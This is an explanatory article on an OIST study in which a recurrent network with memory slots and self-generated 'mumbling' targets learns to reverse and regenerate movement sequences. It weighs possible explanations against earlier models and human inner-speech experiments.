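Psychologists disagree about whether separate slots explain the limits of human memory. On one account, associated with a 1997 paper by Luck and Vogel, visual working memory has a small number of slots. In the simplest version, a person remembers the items that get a slot well and loses the rest. On the rival account, all the items share one resource that can be divided in any proportion, so each added item makes memory of the others less precise.

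In a typical experiment, people briefly see several coloured squares and, after a delay, use a colour wheel to report the colour that appeared at one marked location. As the number of squares increases, their answers spread further from the right colour. They also sometimes report the colour of a different square.

*A single inference process underlies the behavior and neural circuits of working memory* (Gong, Belledonne and Yildirim, 2026) presents a model called MemGP that reproduces these patterns. For every combination of location and colour, the model estimates how strongly the memory represents that colour at that location. It bases these estimates on a fixed number of reference points, much as a forecaster estimates temperatures across a country from a limited number of weather stations. Each item usually depends on several points, which it can share with other items. Because the number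 of points is fixed, the same points have to describe more items as items are added.

MemGP forms memories by minimising an objective of the same kind as free energy. During the delay, it has no new evidence and works from its previous estimate. The model forgets during this time because the penalty for departing from the prior pulls the memory back towards that prior.

In simulations, the average error was 15.1 degrees on the colour wheel with two items and 33.4 degrees with four. Gong and colleagues varied the number of reference points from 25 to 196. More points reduced the error regardless of the number of items, but the error still rose with each increase in the number of items. Attention could also move precision from one item to another. When a cue during the delay switched from item A to item B, the error for A rose by 12.1 degrees and the error for B fell by 4.0.

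Gong and colleagues fitted four standard descriptions of memory error to the model's answers. For all 20 simulated participants, the best fit was a description in which precision varies across items and trials. It fitted better than a fixed limit on the number of items or a version in which several slots can hold copies of one item. The comparison used MemGP's errors and no new human data, so it shows how the model behaves. The link to people comes from earlier experiments, in which variable precision also fitted better than fixed precision.

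Gong and colleagues present MemGP as a way to reconcile the slot and resource accounts. Its reference points come in whole numbers, like slots, while the precision of each item varies continuously. Its memory still differs from a set of built-in slots. A network with an empty slot can store a second item there without making the first less precise, and has to overwrite something only when the slots run out. In people, precision already declines at small loads. A network that does better with more slots therefore gives no reason to think that people have slots, and it is probably wrong as a model of human capacity.

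The case for separating storage from control still holds despite this objection, because it doesn't depend on how capacity is divided. The controller only needs to be able to fetch any item by its position using the same instruction. MemGP does this by looking up a colour by its location, with one rule for every colour. However, sharing capacity lets items interfere with each other. In the simulations, the model was more likely to report the wrong item's colour when the items were close together or numerous. The equivalent mistake in reversing a list would be to put the right item in the wrong place, which built-in slots are well suited to prevent.

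## What was the new model asked to do, and what did memory slots and inner speech add?

Queißer and Tani had their network reverse the order of patterns and regenerate patterns it had received. Built-in memory slots should help most with tasks like these, where a network has to keep items in order.

Together, OIST's press release and Cohen's report, which reproduces four captions from the article's figures, describe the network's main parts, the form of the tasks and some of the comparisons. Both describe which networks did better, but neither gives an effect size, the number of training sequences or the number of networks the researchers trained.

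### The parts of the network

According to the caption of the model diagram, the network has a linguistic layer, three stacked proprioceptive layers and additional memory connections. Proprioceptive signals in a robot are usually joint angles, so a pattern in this simulation was presumably a movement, stored as a sequence of joint angles.

The 2021 block-stacking network also had to predict camera images, but the caption for the new model mentions no visual layer. Without images, a network can be much smaller, and the new tasks could focus on the order of the patterns and what to do with them. But success at these tasks is no evidence that the network could handle an unfamiliar object.

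According to Queisser's 2023 grant report, the laboratory gets a module to work as a memory by restricting the connections between it and the rest of the network. The researchers expect the module's function to emerge during training, and don't program the network to store one thing and fetch another. For example, if a module can only keep a copy of a signal and give it back, storage is about the only thing the network can learn to use it for.

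Queisser planned to replace the 2021 network's fixed shift-and-stretch operation with operations the network would learn itself. Reversing the order of patterns needs no such operation, because it changes only the order in which the patterns are read.

### One trial from start to finish

The researchers set three tasks, numbered I, II and III, and the network marks the start of each with its own language output. Cohen adds that every task consisted of patterns unfolding over time, followed by a goal in language. With three invented movements and an invented goal word, a trial probably runs like this:

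1. The network receives the joint angles for three movements: raise the arm, swing it, dip it.
2. It stores the movements, using its memory modules if it has any.
3. The program sets the goal, which is that the linguistic layer should produce the word "reverse".
4. By active inference, the program searches for hidden states that would make the network produce that word. In training, "reverse" always came with movements in the opposite order, so the same hidden states should also produce "dip, swing, raise".
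5. The researchers compare the movements with the correct answer.

In this account, the network is given its instruction as a goal word that it has to produce. This is an odd way to give an instruction, but it follows from active inference, which always treats a goal as an outcome to bring about. Similarly, an actor who has learned several speeches can recall one by saying its opening line.

A goal in words also gives the network less help than the goals in the 2021 study, which were pictures of the finished tower. The program in that study could check the colour and position of every block in a plan against the picture. The word "reverse" doesn't specify which movements to reverse, so the network has to get them from its memory modules or its recurrent state. This makes the tasks a fairly direct test of memory.

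If the goal comes after the patterns, the network has to store them before it has any instruction to reverse them, so it cannot reverse a list while storing it, the way Chen and colleagues' monkeys apparently did. The obvious method is to store the movements as they arrive and choose the order of reading later. But the caption places the language output "at the start of the task", and if that means the start of the whole trial, the network could reverse the movements while storing them.

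"Reversing" could mean playing three movements in the opposite order while leaving each one intact, or running a single movement backwards. OIST's phrase, "reversing the order of and regenerating patterns", fits the first meaning better. Reordering is also the better test of content-agnostic processing, because the network can handle each movement as a unit, whatever it contains.

Regenerating means producing a pattern again, and Cohen adds that this happens after a delay. Neither Cohen nor OIST describes a third operation or matches the operations to the task numbers. Queisser's grant report mentions repetition and counting tasks in what looks like an early stage of the same work, so at least one of the three tasks may have required the network to do something a set number of times.

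### What the memory slots added

The researchers tried different memory structures on tasks of varying difficulty. OIST reports that networks with multiple slots generalised better at both reversing and regenerating, and Cohen writes that they did better than networks with one slot or none.

If the argument for slots is right, they should give an advantage at reversing. A network with a single slot that holds one movement could store "raise" there, but it would have to keep "swing" and "dip" in its recurrent state, along with the goal and its place in the task.

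The advantage in regenerating patterns is more informative because that task involves no reordering. If slots help a network regenerate patterns it wasn't trained on, they probably work by keeping an accurate copy that attractors can't pull towards a familiar pattern. Queißer and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2021 with blocks in new colours.

But extra slots also add connections, and a network with more adjustable weights may do better for that reason alone. Researchers can rule this out by enlarging the recurrent layers of the network with fewer slots until both networks have the same number of weights. Neither OIST nor Cohen mentions such a control.

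How the slots connect to the network may matter as much as how many there are. Queisser's grant report attributes the improvement on repetition and counting tasks to "a certain class of working memory connectivity", not to the number of modules. OIST's phrase "different memory structures" could also include differences in wiring. The result may therefore be that several slots help when connected in a particular way, which is narrower than the headline claim. It also gives no reason to expect that adding more slots would keep improving the network.

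### What the network learns to say

The training data contain a stream of movements and a stream of language side by side. Self-mumbling targets fill a set number of places in the language stream that would otherwise be empty. For the invented trial above, the training data might look like this:

| Stage | Movement target | Language target without self-mumbling | Language target with self-mumbling |
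|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | none | "reverse" | "reverse" |
| First movement | dip | silence | "mm" |
| Second movement | swing | silence | "mm" |
| Third movement | raise | silence | "mm" |

Both versions teach the same movements. In the version with self-mumbling, the program also measures the error in the mumbles and includes it in the free energy that training reduces. A network that made all three movements correctly but mumbled only twice would still have an error to correct.

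The caption of the figure comparing the two kinds of training describes the targets as "introducing the concept of counting and cardinality". Counting means going through a set one item at a time, with one word or mark for each. Cardinality is the number of items in the set. A young child may be able to point at three bricks and recite "one, two, three", yet start again when asked how many there are. That child can count in a sense but hasn't yet understood that the last word gives the total.

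A recurrent network can easily lose count when it repeats a movement. Suppose it has to wave four times. The arm is in the same position at the end of the second wave as at the end of the third, so its position doesn't show how many waves remain. The network has to keep that count somewhere else and update it once per wave. A target that requires one mumble for each wave, and then silence, trains the network directly to keep this count.

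If the network mumbled "one", "two", "three", each word would record the count so far. If it repeated the same sound, each mumble would mark only one more item, and the network would still need to keep the total in its hidden state or its memory. OIST's phrase "a certain number of times" suggests one repeated sound, but the caption's reference to cardinality would fit number words at least as well.

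It also matters whether the network receives its own mumbles as input. Queisser's grant report refers to earlier networks running in a closed loop, where each prediction serves as input for the next step. In such a network, a mumble at one step can directly affect the movement at the next. A standard PV-RNN has no such input. Its language and movements come from connected hidden layers, so learning to mumble can change those layers and improve the movements even if the mumbles are never fed back. Cohen writes that the signals let the system guide its own behaviour step by step, which suggests a loop, but neither Cohen's report nor the release describes how the network is connected.

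### What self-mumbling added

Adding the targets improved performance. According to OIST's release, the gains were largest for multitasking and tasks with many steps. OIST's caption to the release's illustration, *Abstract representation of AI "self-mumbling"* (2026), instead lists multitasking and "complex pattern generation", and attributes the gains to inner speech and the memory design together.

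In machine learning, multitask learning usually means training one network to do several tasks with the same weights. It doesn't mean doing two things at once. OIST probably uses "multitasking" in the machine learning sense, since the article's title refers to "multitask generalization" and Queißer talks about rapid task switching in the release.

The invented movements show why this is difficult. After "raise, swing, dip", a network begins with "dip" if it has to reverse the list and with "raise" if it has to regenerate it. The second movement is "swing" in both tasks, so the arm's position halfway through the swing doesn't show which task is under way. Unlike a network that does only one task, this network can choose the right third movement only if it still has some record of the goal.

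Tasks with many steps are harder for a simpler reason, which is that mistakes accumulate. Suppose that a network gets each step right 98% of the time, that self-mumbling raises this to 99%, and that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing a whole task without a mistake is then the figure for one step multiplied by itself once for every step:

| Steps in the task | 98% per step | 99% per step | Difference |
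|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 1 percentage point |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 9 percentage points |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 24 percentage points |

These illustrative figures show how the same small improvement at every step produces a much larger gain on long tasks. Such a gain is therefore weak evidence that self-mumbling especially suits long tasks. To test that, researchers would need to compare the error at each step to see whether the benefit grows as the task goes on.

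Cohen writes that the biggest gains came from self-mumbling, not from the memory slots, but the release doesn't rank the two. The figure Cohen reproduces compares networks with and without the targets on T1, presumably task I, and its caption gives no comparison with the effect of memory. The figure covers only that task, so it can't show by itself that the benefit was larger in multitasking.

The order of the experiments makes the two contributions hard to rank in any case. OIST describes the researchers as studying memory first and then adding self-mumbling. Cohen likewise describes the benefit of inner speech in combination with several memory modules. Together, the two accounts cover only some of the possible designs:

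| Memory | Without self-mumbling targets | With self-mumbling targets |
|---|---|---|
| No slot | Worse than several slots | Neither account gives a result |
| One slot | Worse than several slots | Neither account gives a result |
| Several slots | Better than one or none | Better still |

The empty cells matter because the two features may depend on each other. If self-mumbling helped a network with no slots as much as one with several, its benefit would be separate from that of memory and would simply add to it. If it helped only networks with several slots, the language would probably be directing how the slots are used, perhaps by marking when to move between them. OIST's claim that the two work well in combination is compatible with both explanations.

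### What was new in the tests

The meaning of a claim about generalisation depends on what the researchers left out of training. Cohen describes improvement on "new task combinations" and later on tasks the system had never seen, which are different claims. For example, a network might practise reversing three movements and regenerating four, and then have to reverse four, which combines an operation and a length it had only practised separately. An entirely new task would require an operation the network had never practised.

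The new tasks were much more likely to be new combinations of familiar operations than new operations. The network learns a separate language output for each task in training, so it would have no word to produce for an operation it had never practised, and therefore no way of receiving the goal. OIST also describes the network as learning "general methods and operations", which fits a test in which the operations are familiar and something else is new.

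Combinations vary a lot in difficulty. A network that has reversed lists of two, three and five movements may manage four only because it falls between familiar lengths. Reversing six would be a harder test because six exceeds the longest list it practised. Movements unlike any in the training data would test whether the network can apply the operation regardless of content. The release and Cohen's report don't specify which of these cases the researchers held out, so it is unclear how large an achievement "generalised better" describes.

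### Inside the trained network

Cohen reports that, under the best conditions, a clear hierarchy emerged in the network, with different layers handling timing, memory and control. In 2023, Queisser's grant report described a similar result, in which adding memory modules to networks for proprioception and language led to a hierarchical organisation without any explicit constraint to produce one.

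How surprising this is depends on whether the researchers gave each layer its own time constant, as in the PV-RNN used in *Leading or Following?* (2021), a study of robots that imitate each other. If they did, the usual division of work between slow and fast layers would be expected. If all three proprioceptive layers had the same time constant and one still came to change more slowly than the others during training, the network would have learned the hierarchy. Queisser's remark about constraints suggests the second case, but the remark was about the earlier networks.

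The hierarchy also appeared in the networks that performed best, but it may not have caused their good performance. Those networks differed from the others in their memory or training, and either difference could have produced the hierarchy and the better scores independently of each other. A stronger test would compare networks of identical design that happened to develop more or less of a hierarchy.

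Cohen also reports that the network kept content separate from control, with the memory modules holding the information and the self-generated language guiding its use. In such a network, the control layers should behave almost identically when reversing "raise, swing, dip" and "nod, twist, point", and only the memory contents should differ. Researchers can check this by swapping the memory contents between two trials. If the network then reverses the swapped-in movements instead of the original ones, the control layers were working from the memory slots and had no copy of their own. The release doesn't mention the separation, and Cohen doesn't describe how the researchers measured it.

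In a grant report, Queisser makes the stronger claim that the 2021 network's control signals were specific to the task but independent of the kind of data, so the same signals would work for images and joint angles. A network that handles both movement and language could be a good way to test this, for example by teaching it to reverse only movements and then having it reverse a list of words.

Cohen credits the separation to the slots in one passage and to inner speech in another. The slots must contribute, because without them the network can hold the content only in its recurrent state. Examining the networks with several slots and no mumbling could show whether self-mumbling adds to the separation. If their control layers already treated every pattern alike, the mumbling must have improved performance in some other way, such as by helping the network keep count.

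## Why might talking to itself help a network?

The network trained with self-mumbling targets did better than the one trained without them, but that comparison can't show why, because adding the targets changed several things at once. The network had something to produce at every step, its training data marked how many steps there were, and it had one more thing to learn. If its mumbles returned to it as input, it also had a new place to keep information.

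Cohen reports the researchers' explanation that inner speech helps separate control from content by guiding how the network uses its memory slots. A mumble that marks "next item" is the same whether the next item is a swing or a nod, so a network guided by its mumbles would handle both the same way. If this explanation is right, self-mumbling should help most with movements that were not in the training data.

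A simpler explanation is that the targets are extra labels. Joint angles arrive as one continuous stream, with no marks between movements. A target with one mumble per movement supplies those marks. If so, the network would benefit from them whether or not it ever used its own speech, and any other signal with the same information, such as a number on a separate output, should help just as much.

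The mumbles could also serve as memory. A person doing press-ups can put a coin on the floor after each one and count the coins to keep track. A network that receives its own mumble as input at the next step could keep a tally in a similar way. If so, mumbling should not help a network whose outputs don't return to it, and a network without mumbling should catch up if given more memory of another kind.

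Finally, extra targets of any kind might regularise training, making it harder for the network to memorise its examples. The same hidden units have to produce both movements and mumbles, so the network has less freedom to store each trial separately. If this is the whole explanation, the content of the targets doesn't matter, and the advantage should shrink as training data grows.

### Four control experiments

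Researchers could tell these explanations apart with four controls. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the advantage of the mumbling network.

| Control experiment | Speech guides control | Extra labels | Extra memory | Regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless targets of equal length | Lost | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Outputs not fed back | Lost, if the words themselves do the guiding | Kept | Lost | Kept |
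| Self-talk blocked only at test time | Lost, if the words themselves do the guiding | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Non-mumbling network enlarged to match | Kept | Kept | Reduced | Kept |

The mumbles may already be one meaningless sound, repeated, with all their information in their number and timing. If so, replacing "mm" with "ba" would change nothing. A better way to make the targets meaningless would be to shuffle the mumbles between trials, so that a trial with three movements might get the five mumbles from another trial. The training data would contain as much language as before, but it would be unrelated to the steps.

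The shuffled control would also account for a side effect of the free-energy formula, which adds the prediction error to w times the divergence. A mumble is harder to predict than silence, so mumbling increases the error and makes the divergence a smaller share of the total, as lowering w would. Ahmadi and Tani found that performance depends on w, so mumbling might improve a network whose w was slightly too high for a reason unrelated to speech.

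Blocking self-talk at test time is simple only if the network receives its own words as input. In a standard PV-RNN the outputs don't return as inputs, so switching off the language output would leave the movements unchanged. Researchers would instead have to switch off the hidden units that produce the language. They would also need to check that the goal contained only the task word. If it also included the right number of mumbles, the program would be giving the network the number of steps along with the instruction.

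Neither OIST nor Cohen reports any of the four controls. They describe only one comparison, between training with the targets and training without them, and all four explanations predict its result. Press releases and news reports usually leave out controls, so Queißer and Tani may have run some. For now, the best evidence about the explanations comes from earlier models.

### Labels that change how a network represents things

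In *Towards a Vygotskyan Cognitive Robotics* (2011), Mirolli and Parisi describe their model in which learning names improved a network's categories. One part of the network learned to respond to each category of object it saw with the right action, and another learned to imitate words it heard. They then trained the connections between the two parts until the network could name an object it saw and act correctly on a word it heard.

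To measure the network's categories, the researchers treated the activity of its hidden units as a point in space, with one dimension for each unit. Objects that call for the same action form a cloud of points. Good categories are small clouds that lie far apart, because the network can easily choose the right action. After the network learned the names, its clouds shrank and moved apart, whether the words came from someone else or the network produced them itself, aloud or internally.

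Those words named the objects, whereas the OIST mumbles mark steps, but Mirolli and Parisi's explanation for the effect of labels would apply to steps too. A network that learns to produce "red" for a car, an apple and a flower tends to develop similar internal states for all three, because all three have to lead to the same output. If the OIST network has to produce "three" during the third movement, whatever that movement is, its states at that point should become more alike across trials. This would give it a marker for "third item" that hardly depends on the item.

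If so, the extra labels would cause the network to separate control from content, and the two explanations would describe different stages of the same process. This works best with number words. With a repeated "mm", every mumble has the same target, so the labels train the network to represent that a movement is under way, but it has to learn which movement without their help.

The categorisation model's task was also simpler than the OIST tasks in one important way, because each object had only one correct action. In the OIST study, the network has to follow the same movement with different ones, depending on the task.

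In a more ambitious test of labels, Yan, Carnevale and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent to act in a 3D virtual playroom by imitating recordings of people (*Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition*, 2022). They first built a separate captioning module, using about 2 billion images without captions and 78,000 that people had captioned. In one version, the module had to write a caption for each uncaptioned image so that another network could reconstruct the image from the caption. This objective has the same form as the PV-RNN's, with the caption in place of the random units z. The module did as well as one trained in the ordinary way on three times as many captions.

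The researchers then froze the module and used it to caption what the agent saw during training. The agent had to produce these captions as well as imitate people, and training used its captioning errors to adjust the parts of the network that choose actions. The agent also learned to judge whether a caption matched an image.

To test what the captions added, Yan and colleagues chose drums as a new object. They removed every captioned image that showed or mentioned a drum, and every recording in which the instruction mentioned one. They then added as few as 150 captions about drums. The resulting agent could lift a drum, deliver it to another character and answer questions about it, although it had never practised a task involving drums.

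In this study, "speech" served largely as training targets. A separate signal marked when the agent should produce a caption and when it should talk to others, so the design did not require it to describe a drum to itself while lifting one. The content of the captions must also have mattered, because shuffled captions could not have linked the word "drum" to the look of a drum. Regularisation alone therefore can't explain the result. The captions taught the agent what an object was but did not help it keep track of where it was in a task.

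### Learning to count, with and without words

Models of counting are a closer comparison, since the OIST targets introduce counting. *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks* (Dulberg, Webb and Cohen, 2021) used the give-N task, in which an experimenter asks a child for, say, three toys from a pile. The agent learned through trial and error, with rewards, to select N items from a row of ones and zeros. A network with its own memory component improved abruptly partway through training, as children often do when learning to count.

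*A computational model of learning to count in a multimodal, interactive environment* describes a single network that learned several number tasks by observing demonstrations, including counting objects in space, counting events over time, and a version of give-N. Learning the subtasks one after another helped it learn the full task. It also developed a way to update its memory each time it counted an object, without a special component for this.

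That result supports the extra-label explanation, because demonstrations and subtasks break counting into steps much as mumbles would. It also suggests that a network can learn to update a count once per item if its training makes the items distinct enough.

A child can also keep count by pointing. Thompson, Sheahan and Summerfield (2023) built a network that uses eye movements for this. It views a scene in a series of glimpses, and its recurrent memory receives both what it sees and where it is looking. The eye-movement signal is an output that returns to the memory as an extra input. The network could count kinds of objects that were absent from its training. The later journal article, *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model* (2024), proposes that the brain's parallel visual pathways could work this way to represent the number of items separately from their identity.

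This is content-agnostic processing in the strict sense, and the network does it without language. Queißer and colleagues had already reported a similar result with a block-stacking network that didn't talk to itself either. So inner speech isn't necessary for separating control from content, although it may be one way to do it. The researchers built separate streams or separate memories into both networks, which may have had much of the effect that the mumbles are supposed to have.

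### Agents that hear their own words

The eye-movement experiment shows that feeding a network's output back to it can help it count, but it didn't compare networks with and without the loop. Clowes and Morse, in *Scaffolding Cognition with Words* (2005), made that comparison with speech. Their simulated agents moved a small window over a screen of geometric shapes. At the start of each game, and again from time to time, an agent received a word meaning top, bottom, left or right. It then had to find a shape, grab it and carry it to that side.

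The network had only 50 inputs and 14 outputs, with no hidden layer. Five of the outputs were words, and most of the others controlled the window. Clowes and Morse trained the agents with a genetic algorithm, which tries many versions of a network and breeds the next generation from the most successful ones. An agent's fitness was the product of its scores in the four games, so an agent that scored zero in any game had a fitness of zero.

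Some agents always received their own words through the inputs used for commands. Others could switch this loop on and off, and a control group had no loop. Agents with a loop reached high fitness in far fewer generations and typically did well in three or four of the games, which agents without one never did reliably.

In the agents with a switch, the loop was usually off in early generations and on in later ones. Every such agent that evolved past 1,000 generations used the loop. Clowes and Morse suppose that an agent's own words are only noise until it has learned what they mean.

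A loop adds connections, so the agents with one might have benefited simply from having more memory. To check, Clowes and Morse gave the agents without a loop five more outputs that returned as inputs, which gave them more memory than the agents with a loop. The agents without a loop improved slightly but still performed significantly worse than those with one. The OIST study needs a very similar control.

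The extra memory may have helped so little because every agent already received its whole output, including its words, as input at the next step. The control group therefore had a record of what it had just said, and lacked only a path from its own words to the inputs used for commands. An agent with this path that has learned to carry shapes upwards when it hears "up" can use the same connections when it produces "up" itself, and so stay on task until the next command arrives.

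The benefit seems to have come more from self-instruction than from storage. Mirolli and Parisi cite the study as evidence about memory because the agents could repeat commands to themselves. They describe the behaviour fairly but leave out the control with extra memory. Their own simulations are better evidence for storage. When agents used signals to remember what others had communicated, as well as to communicate, the signals evolved more readily and the agents' fitness rose.

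Clowes and Morse set no targets for the words, and fitness depended only on moving shapes, so neither labels nor regularisation can explain their result. This shows that speech can help by another route, but the comparison with the OIST network is limited because that network's training data specify when to mumble. A network that repeats a command has already learned a response to the word. If the mumbles are only a count, the OIST network would have to learn how to use them from scratch.

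Other researchers have proposed similar loops for communication and self-awareness, but these proposals don't directly address whether a loop improves generalisation. Luc Steels argued that an agent can find and repair errors in its language by processing its own speech as if someone else had produced it, according to the review *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* (Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues, 2021). *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (Chella, Pipitone and colleagues, 2020) outlines a robot with a loop based on Baddeley's model of working memory. According to Geraci and colleagues' review, this robot adds knowledge from long-term memory to each word it rehearses.

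### Storing a rule or keeping to it

Granato, Borghi and Baldassarre (2020) went further in distinguishing the functions inner speech might have in *A computational model of language functions in flexible goal-directed behaviour*. They modelled the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard test of mental flexibility. A person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and has to work out the current rule after being told only "correct" or "not correct". After a run of correct answers, the experimenter changes the rule without warning.

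The model's working memory has one unit for each rule. A unit's activity sets how likely the model is to choose its rule. This activity drifts back towards a neutral level between uses. In each turn, the language component stores the chosen rule before the model sorts the card, as silent repetition would. After the feedback, the language component strengthens the rule if it worked or weakens it if it failed.

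Granato and colleagues fitted the model to the results of students who had taken the test, then switched off parts of the language component.

| Language contribution removed | Total errors | Runs of ten correct answers (maximum 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.35 | 6.0 |
| Storing the rule | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| After "not correct" | 20.41 | No significant difference |
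| After "correct" | 54.71 | 0.06 |
| All of the above | 60.82 | 0.12 |

The storing function made no significant difference, but the model failed almost completely without the function that strengthened a successful rule. Granato and colleagues conclude that language helped mainly by keeping attention on the rule that worked. This favours guidance over storage as the explanation. Their test was close to the test-time control, because they removed the language after fitting the model.

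The result depends heavily on how the researchers fitted the model, though. The best fit had a forgetting rate of 0.97 on a scale where 1 is the fastest, so a rule that had just worked would quickly lose its advantage unless language restored it. Restoring a fading rule could count as a kind of storage. The researchers also specified what the language component did, so switching off its functions shows how their model works but can't show what a network would learn to use speech for.

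A version of the model without language, fitted to the same students, did about as well. Its memory units were less sharply separated, but it had other settings to compensate. *A computational model of inner speech supporting flexible goal-directed behaviour in Autism*, a follow-up, notes that a still earlier version without inner speech had reproduced the results of young adults, older adults and two groups of patients. Removing language from a system tuned to rely on it can therefore do great damage even if the system could have been tuned to work without it. Likewise, blocking the OIST network's mumbling at test time could show that the trained network used it, but not that mumbling was the only way to learn the task.

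Researchers can also replace the words instead of removing them. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (February 2026) describes agents that imitate behaviour and generate language between observing a scene and acting on it. The language depends on the history of behaviour rather than the state at a single moment, and it emphasises actions over objects, as in "moving left to coordinate" instead of "the box is on the left". It is meant to make the imitation steerable. If someone substitutes different words and the behaviour changes to match, the words are guiding it. The same test would work in the OIST network if its mumbles return as input. For example, adding a mumble halfway through a movement should make the network move on too early.

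*Rethinking inner speech through linguistic active inference* (Yao, 2025) proposes that inner speech in people changes prior expectations and so reduces prediction error. Words might guide a network that minimises free energy in the same way. If the OIST network is a PV-RNN, this could be tested without new training. At the boundary between two movements, the prior should be closer to the posterior in the mumbling network than in the network trained without mumbling. That would show that mumbling training had improved the network's expectations, though extra labels could have the same effect.

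### The most likely explanation

The extra labels are probably the main source of the gain in the OIST study, and they probably help by separating control from content more clearly. Labels are the only ingredient that the researchers certainly added, while their network may not have the loop that the memory explanation needs. The drum experiment also shows that relevant language targets can change how an agent acts. A count would be most useful in tasks with many steps, where OIST reports some of its largest gains.

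Counting explains the gains in multitasking less well. A count of three is the same in the reversing task as in the regenerating task, so the network can't use it to tell which task it is doing. Counting might help indirectly if both tasks come to share one counter, leaving more of the recurrent state free to hold the goal.

Storage alone is the weakest of the four explanations. The OIST network already has memory slots, extra memory did little for Clowes and Morse's agents, and the storing function made no difference in the card-sorting model. The network could still be instructing itself through a loop, if it receives its own mumbles as input.

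The evidence for labels is only moderate because it comes from other networks doing other tasks. None of these earlier studies compared useful words with shuffled ones in a task that requires keeping track of steps, so regularisation could account for some or even most of the OIST gain. If shuffled mumbles helped the OIST network as much as the real ones, both the label explanation and the researchers' own would be wrong.

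## Does inner speech help people in the same way?

In OIST's release, Queißer says that exploring inner speech gives "fundamental new insights into human biology and behavior". Studying the network can give such insights only if self-talk also helps people hold a sequence, count, switch between tasks and learn new ones. Psychologists have studied these abilities by stopping people from talking to themselves, and by comparing people who often talk to themselves with people who rarely do.

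### Blocking the inner voice

The standard way to stop inner speech is articulatory suppression, in which a person repeats an irrelevant word aloud while doing another task. This occupies the processes that plan speech, so the person can't easily use them for silent talk. If performance on the task drops, inner speech was probably helping. But doing two things at once is hard anyway, so careful researchers add a comparison in which people tap a foot instead, which is about as distracting but doesn't interfere with speech.

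Suppressing inner speech impairs memory for words. The review *Inner Speech: Development, Cognitive Functions, Phenomenology, and Neurobiology* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) cites numerous studies in which it did, whereas tapping out spatial patterns impaired only visual and spatial memory. People usually get better at recalling a list that keeps returning among other lists. *The articulatory determinants of verbal sequence learning* reports two experiments with 154 people in which suppression also reduced this improvement, though less when people heard the lists.

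People's errors show that they store such lists partly as sounds. They recall fewer words when the words take longer to say, and they confuse words that sound alike, such as "bought", "sort" and "taut". A memory slot should hold similar-sounding words as easily as any others. Human inner speech therefore holds much of the content, while in the OIST network the slots hold the content and the mumbles probably mark the steps.

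Task switching more closely parallels the researchers' idea that self-talk guides control. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) describe earlier experiments in which people alternated between adding and subtracting. Suppressing inner speech impaired their performance when they had to remember which operation came next, but not when a symbol or colour showed it, so they seem to have been using inner speech to remind themselves.

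Kompa and Mueller (2020) argue in *How Abstract (Non-embodied) Linguistic Representations Augment Cognitive Control* that words suit this job because a word can act as a sparse, easily handled placeholder for something much more detailed. "Subtract", for example, contains no particular numbers, so the same word works for every subtraction problem. Such placeholders are very similar to the pointers to which Queißer and colleagues compared their block-stacking network's control signals, although Kompa and Mueller's argument is theoretical.

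### Learning a new task

Van 't Wout and Jarrold (2020), in *The role of language in novel task learning*, tested whether people need inner speech less as they practise. Participants saw five pictures, such as a book, a car and a tree, one at a time, and had to find out by trial and error which of five keys went with each. They did 200 trials with each set of pictures, split into two halves of 100. During some halves they said "tick, tick, tick" in time with a metronome, and during others they tapped a foot to the same beat.

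The first experiment had 36 participants. In the second, 32 new participants did one half of each task without any distraction.

| Share of wrong answers | Saying "tick" | Tapping a foot |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first half | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Experiment 1, second half | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| Experiment 2, first half | 28.9% | 22.7% |
| Experiment 2, second half | 8.1% | 7.9% |

Suppression significantly raised errors in the first half of both experiments, but not in the second half of either. The second experiment is the better test of practised performance, because everyone had learned undisturbed before reaching the second half. A Bayesian analysis of that half found moderate evidence for no difference. Saying "tick" was not simply harder than tapping, since the two produced similar error rates in an easy task that showed the correct keys on screen.

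The effect also changed within the first half. Suppression did no extra harm when a picture first appeared, since people had no rule yet to put into words, but the harm then grew and later faded. The harm was to accuracy, not speed, which suggests that inner speech helped people form the right rule but wasn't needed to carry it out.

People may need words only when they start learning a rule. According to *Role of verbal working memory in rapid procedural acquisition*, instructions and four practice trials per rule were enough to create a lasting representation, and verbal memory played little part after that.

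This pattern fits the explanation that the OIST network's mumbles work as extra labels. If words mainly shape what a learner learns, the learner can later do without them. But Van 't Wout and Jarrold's participants practised the same five pictures throughout, whereas Queißer and Tani were interested in performance on new material. People might go back to talking to themselves if the pictures changed.

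### People with little inner speech

Suppression shows what happens when people who normally use inner speech can't use it. Nedergaard and Lupyan instead studied people who say they seldom use it. They recruited 47 people with high scores for inner speech and 46 with low scores from 1,037 who had answered a questionnaire about their inner experience. The questionnaire asked, for example, whether people work through problems by talking silently to themselves.

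The participants recalled lists of five written words in order, judged whether the names of two pictures rhymed, and alternated between adding three and subtracting three.

| Test | More inner speech (47 people) | Less inner speech (46 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar words recalled in the right place, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Similar-sounding words recalled in the right place, out of 5 | 3.43 | 3.02 |
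| Rhymes with matching spelling judged correctly ("bone", "cone") | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Rhymes with different spelling judged correctly ("drawer", "door") | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Correct answers when switching without a cue | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Time per problem when switching without a cue | 2.68 seconds | 2.71 seconds |

People with more inner speech had significantly better recall and judged rhymes more accurately, but the amount of inner speech was unrelated to speed or accuracy in task switching. In the memory and rhyme tests, people with little inner speech who reported talking aloud did about as well as people with more inner speech. Speech apparently helped whether it was silent or aloud, which is consistent with inner speech and private speech (talking aloud to oneself) serving much the same purpose.

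The task-switching result and the findings of the suppression experiments can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Someone who normally says "now subtract" will struggle when they suddenly can't, while someone who has never relied on words may have another method that works equally well. Nedergaard and Lupyan favour this explanation. Their test could also have missed a modest difference, because the groups were large enough to detect only medium to large effects and nearly everyone answered nearly every problem correctly.

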